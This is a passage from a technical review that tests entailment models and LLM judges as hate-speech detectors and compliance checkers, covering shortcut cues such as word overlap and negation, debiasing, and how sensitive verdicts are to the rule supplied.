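These numbers look less impressive given that 68.8% of the examples are hateful. A detector that flagged everything would beat both BERT models. The wording of the hypothesis also made a large difference. "That is hateful." scored 66.6%, worse than flagging everything, and the average over all wordings was 75.1%. Goldzycher and Schneider chose the best wording using HateCheck itself, so 79.4% is somewhat inflated.

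The categories show where the model went wrong. The last column gives its accuracy after Goldzycher and Schneider added the four strategies described below.

| Kind of text | Correct verdict | One hypothesis | With all strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit dehumanization | Hate speech | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit derogation | Hate speech | 89.3% | 76.4% |
| Neutral statement naming a protected group | Harmless | 96.0% | 96.0% |
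| Profanity without hate | Harmless | 43.0% | 93.0% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | Harmless | 33.3% | 65.4% |
| Negated hateful statement | Harmless | 33.1% | 38.4% |
| Abuse of a person, unrelated to any protected group | Harmless | 7.7% | 78.5% |
| Denouncing hate speech by quoting it | Harmless | 0% | 100% |
| Denouncing hate speech without quotation marks | Harmless | 0% | 8.5% |

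"Harmless" here means only that the text is not hate speech. The model caught nearly all open hostility, but it also flagged hostile texts that fall outside the definition. Hate speech has to target a protected group, such as women or Muslims, and the hypothesis did not state that condition.

Each strategy adds simpler hypotheses and a rule for combining the answers:

- Filtering by target: the model checks hypotheses such as "This text is about women." If it finds no protected group, the verdict becomes harmless.
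- Filtering counterspeech: software separates quoted text from the rest. The post counts as hate speech only if the quotation contains hate speech and the surrounding text supports it.
- Filtering reclaimed slurs: if the text entails "This text is about myself", the verdict becomes harmless.
- Catching dehumanizing comparisons: a text becomes hate speech if it mentions a protected group, has a negative sentiment and is about something such as rats, apes or a plague.

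Together, the four filters raised accuracy on HateCheck by 7.9 points, to 87.3%. The counterspeech filter on its own added 4.6 points, the target filter 3.3, and the other two less than a point each. But adding the target filter means missing some implicit derogation, which often doesn't name its target.

The counterspeech filter also ignores hate speech outside the quotation marks. When Goldzycher and Schneider had it check the surrounding text as well, the filter's whole gain disappeared. They suspect that the model classified the anger of people denouncing hate speech as hate speech.

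They had designed the strategies around errors on HateCheck, so ETHOS, a set of 997 real comments from YouTube and Reddit, is the fairer test. The strategies raised accuracy there from 69.6% to 79.6%, close to the 80.0% of a BERT model trained on ETHOS. The target filter alone added 9.1 points. The counterspeech filter, the most useful one on HateCheck, added nothing. It's unclear how much better 69.6% is than always giving the same answer, because the class shares reported in the paper for ETHOS add up to only 90%.

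### Later tests of the same method

Later results have been weaker. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) applied three of the strategies in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, leaving out the one for dehumanizing comparisons. The strategies improved performance on versions of HateCheck in those languages but mostly lowered it on ordinary sets of tweets. The researchers suspect that their model, which was smaller than the one in the English study, classified the extra hypotheses less accurately. Errors in translating the hypotheses may also have contributed.

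The same study found that training a model on English hate speech data before showing it a few examples in the target language worked better than training it on entailment data first. So entailment training seems most useful when an operator has no labeled examples of the prohibited content in any language.

*Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning* (2024) also found sensitivity to wording. In its tests of four entailment models, changing the verb in the hypothesis could shift the average F1 score by about 20 points. The four models' best scores came from three different wordings, so an operator who replaces one entailment model with another should expect to retest the hypotheses.

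### Explicit, deducible and wrong statements

Rules often concern what a response implies as well as what it states. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), by De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, tests an entailment model on both in an appendix. Two LLMs, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, listed statements they drew from 30 sentences. Half the sentences came from SocialIQA, which describes social situations, and half from COPA, which describes everyday events more briefly. People then labeled each statement factual, deducible or wrong.

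The entailment model, a DeBERTa encoder trained on MultiNLI, took the sentence as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis. The table shows the share of statements the model labeled as entailed.

| Sentences | LLM that listed the statements | Factual | Deducible | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | GPT-4o mini | 97% | 72% | 64% |
| COPA | Mistral Large 2 | 97% | 39% | 18% |
| SocialIQA | GPT-4o mini | 95% | 58% | 86% |
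| SocialIQA | Mistral Large 2 | 85% | 17% | 0% |

The model accepted most factual statements in every row, though shared wording may explain some of this. It accepted deducible statements less often, which is partly correct because a plausible inference is not always an entailment. But if a rule covers what a response implies, the model will miss many breaches that people would see.

The figures for wrong statements are more troubling but less certain, because they rest on few examples. The 86% could be as little as six statements out of seven. The individual errors are more informative than the rates. The model treated "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing" as entailing that the girl steals, and a sentence about a man who anticipated cold weather on his trip as entailing that he experienced it. It even accepted "Bar is at", a fragment that a faulty extraction had produced.

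It also made an error in the opposite direction. One sentence began "Even though she had homework to do that night" and went on to describe Jesse helping someone else study. The model judged that this sentence contradicted the statement that Jesse has to do homework.

In both the accusation example and the counterspeech failures, the text mentions something without endorsing it, and the model treats it as the writer's assertion. The same confusion could easily lead a judge to flag some of the most careful AI responses, although neither study tested AI outputs. A chatbot that refuses a request often repeats part of it, and one that corrects a dangerous claim usually has to state the claim first.

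### Detectors tested against a platform's written rules

None of the tests above used an actual policy, but *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds its dataset around the 41 rules on hate speech that Facebook published in November 2022. The dataset contains 7,704 examples, each matched to a rule, and many of the harmless ones closely resemble violations. *HateModerate* tests Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and two RoBERTa encoders trained on hate speech. None of these detectors is an entailment model or takes a rule as input.

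OpenAI's service had the lowest failure rate across the rules. In a separate comparison, it failed on 1.1% of HateCheck, a general test of hate speech, but 36.5% of the HateModerate test set, which covers one company's rules. OpenAI had not released its training data, which could have included HateCheck, so the gap may overstate the difference in difficulty.

The detectors did worst on the less severe rules, missing on average over half of violations in Facebook's two less serious tiers, compared with 34% in each of the two most serious. One rule prohibits offers of services to change someone's sexual orientation. Such an offer can sound kind, so a detector that has learned to recognize hostility can easily miss it. When Zheng, Liu and colleagues added HateModerate examples to the training data of a RoBERTa encoder, its failure rate on the test set fell from 42.3% to 27.5%.

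Giving the judge the rules does not necessarily make it accurate. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, which read instructions like an LLM but return a choice or a probability instead of text. They aren't entailment models, but their output is similar. With all 41 rules in the input, Jev flagged 98.2% of violations, but its overall accuracy was only 71.2%. These figures imply that it also flagged about two thirds of the harmless sentences. It named the correct rule for only 27.6% of violations. Laya flagged practically every sentence.

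Adding five similar past decisions to the rules raised Jev's rate of naming the correct rule to 54.3%. Jev was most accurate at separating violations from harmless text, at 83.3%, when it was given past decisions without the rules and with arbitrary codes in place of the rules' names. The examples evidently helped Jev more than the text of the policy did. Neither study included an entailment model, so whether one would behave the same way on HateModerate is a guess.

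### The missing direct test

Published tests of entailment encoders on AI outputs and written rules are hard to find, and there may be none. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) uses data that would suit such a test. Each of its 59,997 pairs contains a policy and a record of an agent's actions, with a label for whether the actions violate the policy. An entailment model could take both texts unchanged if they fit within its input limit, but the study compares its own guard model only with LLMs and other guard models. *SafePyramid* likewise tested ten LLMs and five guard models on rules supplied in the prompt.

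The closest work checks legal documents for compliance. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025) takes its premises from the requirements of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and its hypotheses from data processing agreements, the contracts companies sign with firms that handle personal data for them. The entailment label means the agreement's text belongs to the same class of requirement as the premise and complies with it. *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection* (2026) labels its pairs the same way.

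These labels make the task easier than a compliance check. As in *LegalBench*, one label covers both contradictions and unrelated text, so a model could score well by matching topics, even if it can't distinguish a clause that promises to report data leaks from one that refuses to. The agreements, like the contracts in ContractNLI, also record promises rather than conduct.

According to *Privacy Washing* (2026), models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI exceed 90% accuracy on general benchmarks, but a DeBERTa model trained on both reached only 66.34% on a task about statutes in COLIEE 2023, a legal text processing competition. Like policies, statutes are full of conditions and exceptions, so this result is probably a better guide to performance on policy text than the general benchmarks are.

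### What makes a hypothesis easy

Entailment models can do worse on explicit texts than on implicit ones. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 900 Reddit comments about three false or misleading claims, with equal numbers that spread the claim, corrected it or did neither. Corrections tend to be explicit, because they cite evidence or contradict the claim, while comments that spread it often express belief through anger or sarcasm. Yet BART-MNLI had an F1 score of only 0.17 on corrections, compared with 0.36 on belief. Its average over the three classes was 0.33, the same as random guessing. The best LLM judge under the same labels, Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 0.50, and a RoBERTa encoder trained on the comments averaged 0.62.

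The hypotheses probably explain much of this. Deciding whether a comment "corrects misinformation" requires knowing which claim is false, and the comment and hypothesis may not include that information. The standard template also turned the label into an ungrammatical sentence, "This text is about corrects misinformation." With labels written for each topic, BART-MNLI's average rose from 0.31 to 0.54 on the claim about the environment but barely changed on the other two.

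The model therefore needs both an explicit premise and a hypothesis that it can check against that premise without outside facts or an unstated definition. It can check "This text is about women" this way, but "That contains hate speech" depends on a definition it never receives. For AI policies, plain statements such as "The response recommends a dose" are thus more suitable than evaluative ones such as "The response is manipulative". Even a short, factual hypothesis is risky if it concerns something the response only implies.

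## Which surface cues do entailment models rely on?

Entailment models rely most on two surface cues, word overlap and negation. They are more likely to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share words, and contradiction when the hypothesis contains negation words. Both cues come largely from the habits of the people who wrote the training data. The evidence comes from tests on ordinary sentence pairs and questions, so we can only infer how these cues affect compliance verdicts.

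### Guessing the label without the premise

A simple text classifier can label many entailment pairs correctly without seeing the premise, even though a hypothesis such as "The pets are sitting on a couch" is true of some photos and false of others. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labeled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly and about 53% of MultiNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. Researchers now call such a classifier a hypothesis-only baseline.

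The classifier succeeded because the wording of many hypotheses gives away the label. Gururangan and colleagues call these giveaways annotation artifacts. They probably arose because crowd workers had to invent a lot of sentences quickly and fell back on a few tricks:

- For entailment, workers made the premise vaguer. A guitar became an instrument, and an exact number became "some" or "at least".
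- For neutral, they added a plausible detail, often a cause or a purpose.
- For contradiction, they inserted a negation or chose an activity that rules out most others, such as sleeping.

One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock. The neutral hypothesis is that she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradictory one is that she is not taking money for them.

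Workers may have learned some of these tricks from the example in their instructions, which describes two dogs in a field. The example's entailed caption mentions "animals outdoors", and the words "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five strongest signs of entailment in SNLI. Its neutral caption ends with a purpose, "to catch a stick".

Hypothesis length is also a cue. Half of SNLI's neutral hypotheses have nine or more tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

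To test whether models use cues in the data, Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair easy if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard otherwise. The best of three models from that period scored 93% on SNLI's easy pairs and 73% on its hard ones.

Later encoders reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched the training data for phrases that predict a label. In MultiNLI, 80.5% of the hypotheses containing "refused" were contradictions, as were 79.0% of those containing "never". They then selected two groups of test pairs, one in which every such phrase pointed to the right label and one in which every such phrase pointed to a wrong label. RoBERTa scored 96.5% on the first group and 81.4% on the second, and BERT scored 95.2% and 75.0%. The second group may be harder for other reasons too, so the cues may not explain the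 whole gap.

### Word overlap and HANS

A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect cues that depend on both texts, such as shared words. Crowd workers often seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

A model trained on MultiNLI could learn to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs for which this shortcut gives the right answer and 261 for which it fails. In about half of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could get those right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise is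 negated.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to expose the overlap shortcut. It has 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises.

In one example, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor." Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, so a model that relies on word overlap will predict entailment. But the actor paid the doctor in this premise, which does not imply that the doctor paid the actor. The hypothesis would follow if the premise were "The actor was paid by the doctor." The two premises contain the same words, so only a model that uses word order can get both pairs right.

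BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, it was almost always right when the first sentence entailed the second, but scored far below chance (50%) when it didn't. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge." It also scored 0% on pairs that drop a condition, such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced." On HANS, crowd workers averaged 76% and linguists 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they probably weren't relying on word overlap.

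BERT does well on grammar tests that require telling a subject from an object, so the training data is more likely to be at fault than the network. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MultiNLI. But it could also learn new shortcuts from the added pairs. When the only passive sentences in those pairs were ones whose hypotheses don't follow, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypotheses do.

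HANS is still difficult for models trained in the ordinary way. The fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) labeled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailment.

### Measuring the effect of each cue

HANS consists of artificial sentences, so it doesn't measure how much a cue affects verdicts on ordinary ones. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) measured this for BERT and RoBERTa encoders trained on MultiNLI. They had a language model propose patterns in the training data as small programs, such as one that checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. They used statistical tests to narrow 625 candidates to ten. They then had GPT-4o rewrite sentence pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, and measured the drop in the encoder's probability for the label associated with that pattern.

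Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of entailment by 15 percentage points on average. Shortening hypotheses that were more than 1.5 times as long as their premises lowered the probability of neutral by 11 points, and removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 8 points. These figures are upper limits on each pattern's effect, because the rewriting often removed several patterns at once.

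BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The pattern most strongly tied to a label in the data paired a word like "always" in the premise with a word like "never" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction label were ten times as high when this pattern was present, but the test didn't show that either model relied on it. So an operator can't identify a judge's shortcuts just by counting words in its training data.

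### Removing the nouns

Another way to look for shortcuts is to delete words that a reader would need. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested encoders and eight LLMs this way. Their main test deleted every noun from both texts. Other tests deleted the verbs, adjectives or pronouns, shuffled the words, removed the premise, or kept only the nouns and verbs.

They measured the share of above-chance performance that a model retained:

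R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (original score − chance)

A RoBERTa encoder scored 87.8% on MultiNLI with the full text and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3% with three labels, so R, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains without nouns, is 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72%.

They compared MultiNLI with Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. That requirement leaves less room for surface cues that give away the label. The table shows how much of its performance each model retained without nouns.

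| Model | Kind | MultiNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Entailment model | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | LLM | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | LLM | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | LLM | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | LLM | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | LLM | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | LLM | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | LLM | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | LLM that reasons first | 43% | 38% |

The models that answered directly retained 36% to 72% on MultiNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Deleting verbs hurt performance less on both benchmarks. The RoBERTa row uses a base encoder for MultiNLI and a larger one for ANLI.

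Grok 4.7 departed from the pattern by retaining almost as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. This is only weak evidence that reasoning removes the reliance on cues, because Grok was the only reasoning model and was tested on only 400 items per task. Mistral's gap between the two datasets was also fairly small.

#### Memorization or shortcuts?

The LLMs might have done well on damaged MultiNLI pairs because they had memorized the originals. To check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked a model to guess hidden words, measured how predictable each item's rarest words were, and searched training data from the OLMo project for exact 13-word sequences. They found the premises of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MultiNLI's, the reverse of what we would expect if memorization explained the results. Items with premises in the training data were also no more robust. Only seven of 80 comparisons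 between found and unfound items showed a reliable difference, and these differences went in both directions.

The evidence for shortcuts is stronger, though not uniform. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis labeled 54% of MultiNLI pairs correctly. When the researchers removed the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on those pairs than on the rest. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not", "no" and "never", it lost more on those pairs than on the rest. Qwen and the smaller OLMo model followed the same pattern, but the LLMs available to the researchers only through a provider mostly did not.

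The most direct test used 368 new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other LLMs wrote most of the hypotheses, imitating MultiNLI for 168 pairs and avoiding its known giveaways for 148. The other 52 pairs came from revisions of Wikipedia articles. Volunteers checked the labels.

Without nouns, all eight LLMs retained more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the pairs without giveaways (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs, all seven LLMs tested retained more on the pairs without giveaways. No model could have memorized these pairs, so the results are good evidence that MultiNLI's style makes it easier to solve without the nouns. However, the hypotheses without giveaways were also longer, which weakens the comparison.

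A model that can use a shortcut may not need it. With the full text, the LLMs scored 93% to 98% on the pairs without giveaways. A high MultiNLI score could therefore reflect either good inference or heavy use of cues. Encoders were not tested on the new pairs, so the best evidence about them is still HANS and the rewriting experiment.

#### Other effects of missing text

Damaged input also pushed some LLMs toward a single answer. When nouns were removed from the input, Muse Glimmer gave the same label to at least 96% of the items in three tests. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score where they had the models' answer scores. Without the correction, DeepSeek would have appeared to retain 22% on MultiNLI instead of 49%. A compliance judge with a fixed threshold has no such correction, so text unlike its training data could push most of its scores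 to one side.

Models can also answer correctly without the premise by using knowledge from training. On yes-or-no biomedical questions, five LLMs retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without an evidence passage. A judge checking "The response gives the correct dose" could likewise rely on its medical knowledge instead of what the response states.

### Why negation is harder to assess

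Many rules are prohibitions, so negation matters more in compliance checks than in photo captions. Recent studies seem to disagree about how LLMs handle negation.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight LLMs pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 71% for Llama 3.1 8B. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. The negated questions are unnatural, but a model that is confident that Madrid is the capital should be less likely to repeat "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital.

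Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, found much better results on an entailment task. They used simple premises such as "John did not visit PlaceA." The correct answer depends on three numbers:

- p is +1 if the premise affirms an event and −1 if it negates one.
- h is the same for the hypothesis.
- m is 1 if both sentences describe the same event and 0 if they don't.

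The product m × p × h is +1 if the hypothesis is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if the premise doesn't determine which. For the premise about John and the hypothesis "John visited PlaceA," the product is 1 × −1 × 1 = −1, so the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is about PlaceB, m is 0, so the product is 0 despite the negation.

When the premise contained one relevant event and two irrelevant ones, Qwen3-8B was right 99% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89%. The researchers also altered the part of each model's internal state that tracks whether p and h agree. This reversed the answer in over 99% of cases where the two sentences described the same event, which is strong evidence that the models were combining the negations and not just reacting to the word "not".

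But these were two of the best models. Four of the seven that Doan and colleagues tested scored below 60% when the events didn't match. Ordinary sentences were harder too. One test used groups of four MultiNLI pairs that negate the premise, the hypothesis, both or neither. Qwen labeled 80% of the pairs correctly but got all four right in only 55% of the groups. For Phi, the figures were 55% and 18%. The task also excludes sentences such as "No one visited PlaceA", a form that is common in policies.

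#### How both findings can be true

One explanation, from *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is that models register negation, but often not strongly enough to change the answer. The study compared the probabilities that six open-weight LLMs assigned to a right and a wrong next word after prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". The right word was more probable for 92% to 97% of prompts without negation, but for only 45% to 58% of those with it. Even so, adding the negation raised the probability of the right word relative to the wrong one in 95% to 98% of cases.

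Zhou and colleagues traced errors on negated prompts to later layers, where some components promote words associated with the prompt, such as "bird" after "fly". Disabling attention in those layers raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%.

This probably explains much of the apparent disagreement. "Spain" is strongly associated with "Madrid", which works against the negation. John and PlaceA are arbitrary names, so they have few associations that could do the same. The tasks also differ in difficulty, because choosing among three labels is easier than coming up with an alternative answer. Nobody has yet compared the two tasks on matched content.

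Compliance text probably falls between the two. In "This reply does not explain how to build a bomb," the words after "not" are strongly associated with violations, so an LLM judge could detect the negation and still report a violation. Ravuru and Srivastava's finding that negation in the hypothesis favors a contradiction label is better evidence for entailment encoders.

When the behavior is the premise, prohibitions become positive hypotheses. This avoids part of the problem with negation, although the response being judged may still contain it. When the policy is the premise, the "must not" remains, and a separate test is needed to check whether the judge notices if "must not" is changed to "must".

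### How the cues could mislead a compliance judge

The cases below are hypothetical, and their errors are inferred from the cues above, not observed in a tested judge. The premise is a policy rule in the third case and the behavior in the others.

| Cue | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | "Recommending a dose of a medicine is a pharmacist's job, not mine." | "The response recommends a dose of a medicine." | Contradiction | Entailment, a false alarm |
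| Shared words with roles swapped | "The advertiser sent the assistant the user's address." | "The assistant sent the advertiser the user's address." | Neutral | Entailment, a false alarm |
| Shared words with a condition dropped | "If the user is an adult, the assistant may discuss alcohol." | "The assistant may discuss alcohol." | Neutral | Entailment, approval for children too |
| Negation in the hypothesis | "Our phones come with a two-year warranty." | "The response does not mention a competitor." | Entailment | Contradiction, a false alarm |
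| The word "refused" | "I can't help you pick that lock." | "The assistant refused to help." | Entailment | Contradiction, a proper refusal marked as missing |
| Long hypothesis | "Take twice the normal dose." | "The response advises the user to take more medicine than the normal dose." | Entailment | Neutral, a missed violation |
| Added purpose | "Buy this alarm today or your children won't be safe." | "The response frightens the user in order to make a sale." | Entailment | Neutral, a missed violation |

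A refusal that repeats part of the request is at particular risk when the request shares words with the rule.

Cues can also conflict. "I can't recommend a dose of a medicine" shares most of its words with the hypothesis, which favors entailment. But only the premise contains a negation, which favored contradiction in many of the MultiNLI pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted. A judge that relies on the negation could pass this refusal for the wrong reason, and could also miss a violation such as "Don't worry, 800 mg isn't too much, so take it now."

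Most of these shifts change the verdict only when a score is already near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, an extra 0.15 from shared words would turn a score of 0.60 into a reported violation but raise a score of 0.30 only to 0.45. Swapped roles and dropped conditions are more worrying, because BERT got every HANS pair of those kinds wrong.

### What debiased training achieves

The simplest remedy is to delete training pairs containing phrases that give away the label. Liu and colleagues removed SNLI pairs with phrases that predicted a label at least 80% of the time, which left about two thirds of the data. The accuracy of ESIM, an older model, then rose from 68.2% to 70.9% on hard pairs but fell from 87.6% to 86.2% overall. With a cutoff of 50%, only 4% of the data was left, and accuracy fell on hard pairs and overall. Deletion can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues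 point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

Product-of-experts training keeps all the data. Developers first train a biased model, such as a hypothesis-only classifier, that uses only the cues. They then train the main model by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and computing the loss from the product. If the biased model already gives the right answer confidently, learning the same cue would barely reduce the main model's loss. After training, developers use the main model alone.

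Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a small encoder, ELECTRA, on SNLI using a variant that weights each training pair by roughly 1 / c^1.5, where c is the biased model's confidence. A pair with a confidence of 0.4 counts about 3.4 times as much as one with 0.9. ELECTRA's accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while its agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

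That reduction is more meaningful than it looks, because even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%, but only the lower figure is possible if all the scores come from the same test pairs. Two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% would have to agree on at least 46.8% of the pairs, which is more than the reported agreement. If the accuracy was 45.8%, the debiased encoder agreed with the hypothesis-only model about as often as a perfect model would.

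However, 45.8% is far below the 67% that Gururangan and colleagues' simple classifier reached on SNLI. Mathew's biased model evidently missed many cues, which training therefore can't correct for. On 150 pairs with both negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, or only about six pairs. The study's graph of how debiasing strength affects accuracy comes from a simulation.

Ravuru and Srivastava provide a better test because they trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. Product-of-experts training raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.0%. BERT lost at most 1.2 points on MultiNLI. The debiased BERT still scored well below an ordinary RoBERTa on HANS, so choosing a better encoder may help more than debiasing a weaker one. Both debiased encoders scored below chance on all three rounds of ANLI.

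Debiasing can also make a judge miss real violations. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the same method to a dataset of toxic comments. They debiased one model against cues that were mostly mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, and compared it with a model debiased against single insulting words. For each of the eight identity groups in the test, the first model was more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones. Training a compliance judge to give less weight to words such as "dose" could likewise reduce false alarms on refusals but make the judge miss some actual recommendations.

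## Does the verdict change when the rule changes?

Most verdicts stay the same when the rule changes, at least for the small and mid-sized models that researchers have tested most. This is often harmless because the behavior in the test cases looks wrong under almost any policy. But when researchers built cases where the correct answer depends on the rule, judges that answered immediately did little better than guessing, and one of them improved greatly when it reasoned first. None of these judges was an entailment encoder, and the closest test of one, from 2020, is largely inconclusive.

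### How the test works

The test keeps the behavior fixed, word for word, and changes only the rule. Researchers have mostly used these changes:

- Delete the rule, so that the judge receives only the behavior.
- Swap it for a rule about something else.
- Reverse it, for example by turning "must" into "must not".

Rule sensitivity is the share of cases in which the verdict changes:

rule sensitivity = (cases where the new verdict differs from the old one) / (all cases)

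In the ibuprofen example, the chatbot recommended a dose, which its rule forbade, so the correct verdict is "violation." If the operator reverses the rule to "Always recommend a dose when a user asks what to take," the same answer complies, and a judge that still reports a violation is wrong.

Other unchanged verdicts are harmless. If the new rule is "Do not give medical advice," the answer breaks that one too. If the operator deletes the rule, no verdict is correct, and a judge that has to pick one may reasonably rely on what most policies forbid. A judge that answered at random would change half its verdicts, so high sensitivity isn't proof of quality either. Readers need to know how many verdicts should have changed to interpret the sensitivity figure, and few studies report that.

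### Changing real rules

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested all three changes on four general-purpose LLMs and one guard model, Llama Guard 3. Their cases come from OmniCompliance-100K, a dataset that pairs rules with accounts of what a person or organization did. The labels come from the text of enforcement decisions. The 20 domains include European data protection law, US health privacy law and the policies of companies such as Reddit and OpenAI, so many of the cases concern the conduct of people rather than AI systems. The researchers used 200 cases from each of 19 domains and all 146 from the other, and asked the general-purpose LLMs for a one-word verdict.

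The first four columns of figures show how often the verdict changed.

| Model | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule reversed | All changes | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.4% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.9% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
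| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

The LLMs were about as accurate without the rule as with it, and two were slightly more accurate without it. Evidently, they could infer most of the answers from the accounts alone. For instance, an account of a hospital that left patients' files in the street sounds like a violation whichever rule comes with it.

The swap results are more worrying than the deletion results. Each new rule came from a different domain, so a judge might have had to check the hospital against a rule about spam on Reddit. An act can't break a rule that has nothing to do with it, so on a strict reading, nearly every violation should have become compliant. That would have changed about half of all verdicts, but the LLMs changed only 8% to 12%. The prompt may have contributed, since it allowed only two answers, neither of which was "this rule doesn't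 apply", and a model may have judged the case by the law it recognized.

Llama Guard has a different problem. It answered "compliant" in more than 98% of cases, so it had few verdicts to change. If p is the share of "compliant" verdicts before a change and q the share afterwards, two unrelated sets of verdicts would differ at this rate:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

For Llama Guard, p is 0.985 and q is 0.996, so the formula gives 1.9%, a little above the 1.3% observed. For the LLMs, it gives about 50%, so something clearly influenced their verdicts both before and after each change, most likely the story. Sadhu and colleagues adapted Llama Guard by putting each rule where the model expects one of its 14 built-in categories of harm. They attribute its poor results to this mismatch, so the results are weak evidence about guard models designed to take custom rules.

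#### The cut at 300 characters

The prompt contained only the first 300 characters of each rule, or about 50 words. If the relevant part came later, the model never received it, and reversing a later "must" may have left the prompt unchanged. This truncation could partly explain the low sensitivity to deletion and reversal. It is a less convincing explanation for the swap results, because the opening of a rule usually makes its subject clear.

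A second prompt included the whole rule and an instruction to quote the most relevant clause before giving a verdict. On the cases where Llama 3.3 70B had never changed its verdict, no model became significantly more accurate, and Qwen became 2.8 points less accurate. But the two Llama models had little room to improve, since they were already right on about 92% of those cases.

The reversal figures are the least certain because they rest on fewer cases. The researchers reversed rules only by negating "must" or "shall", and many rules contain neither word. The study's totals imply that the researchers could reverse the rule in only about 27% of cases.

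#### When deleting the rule broke a correct verdict

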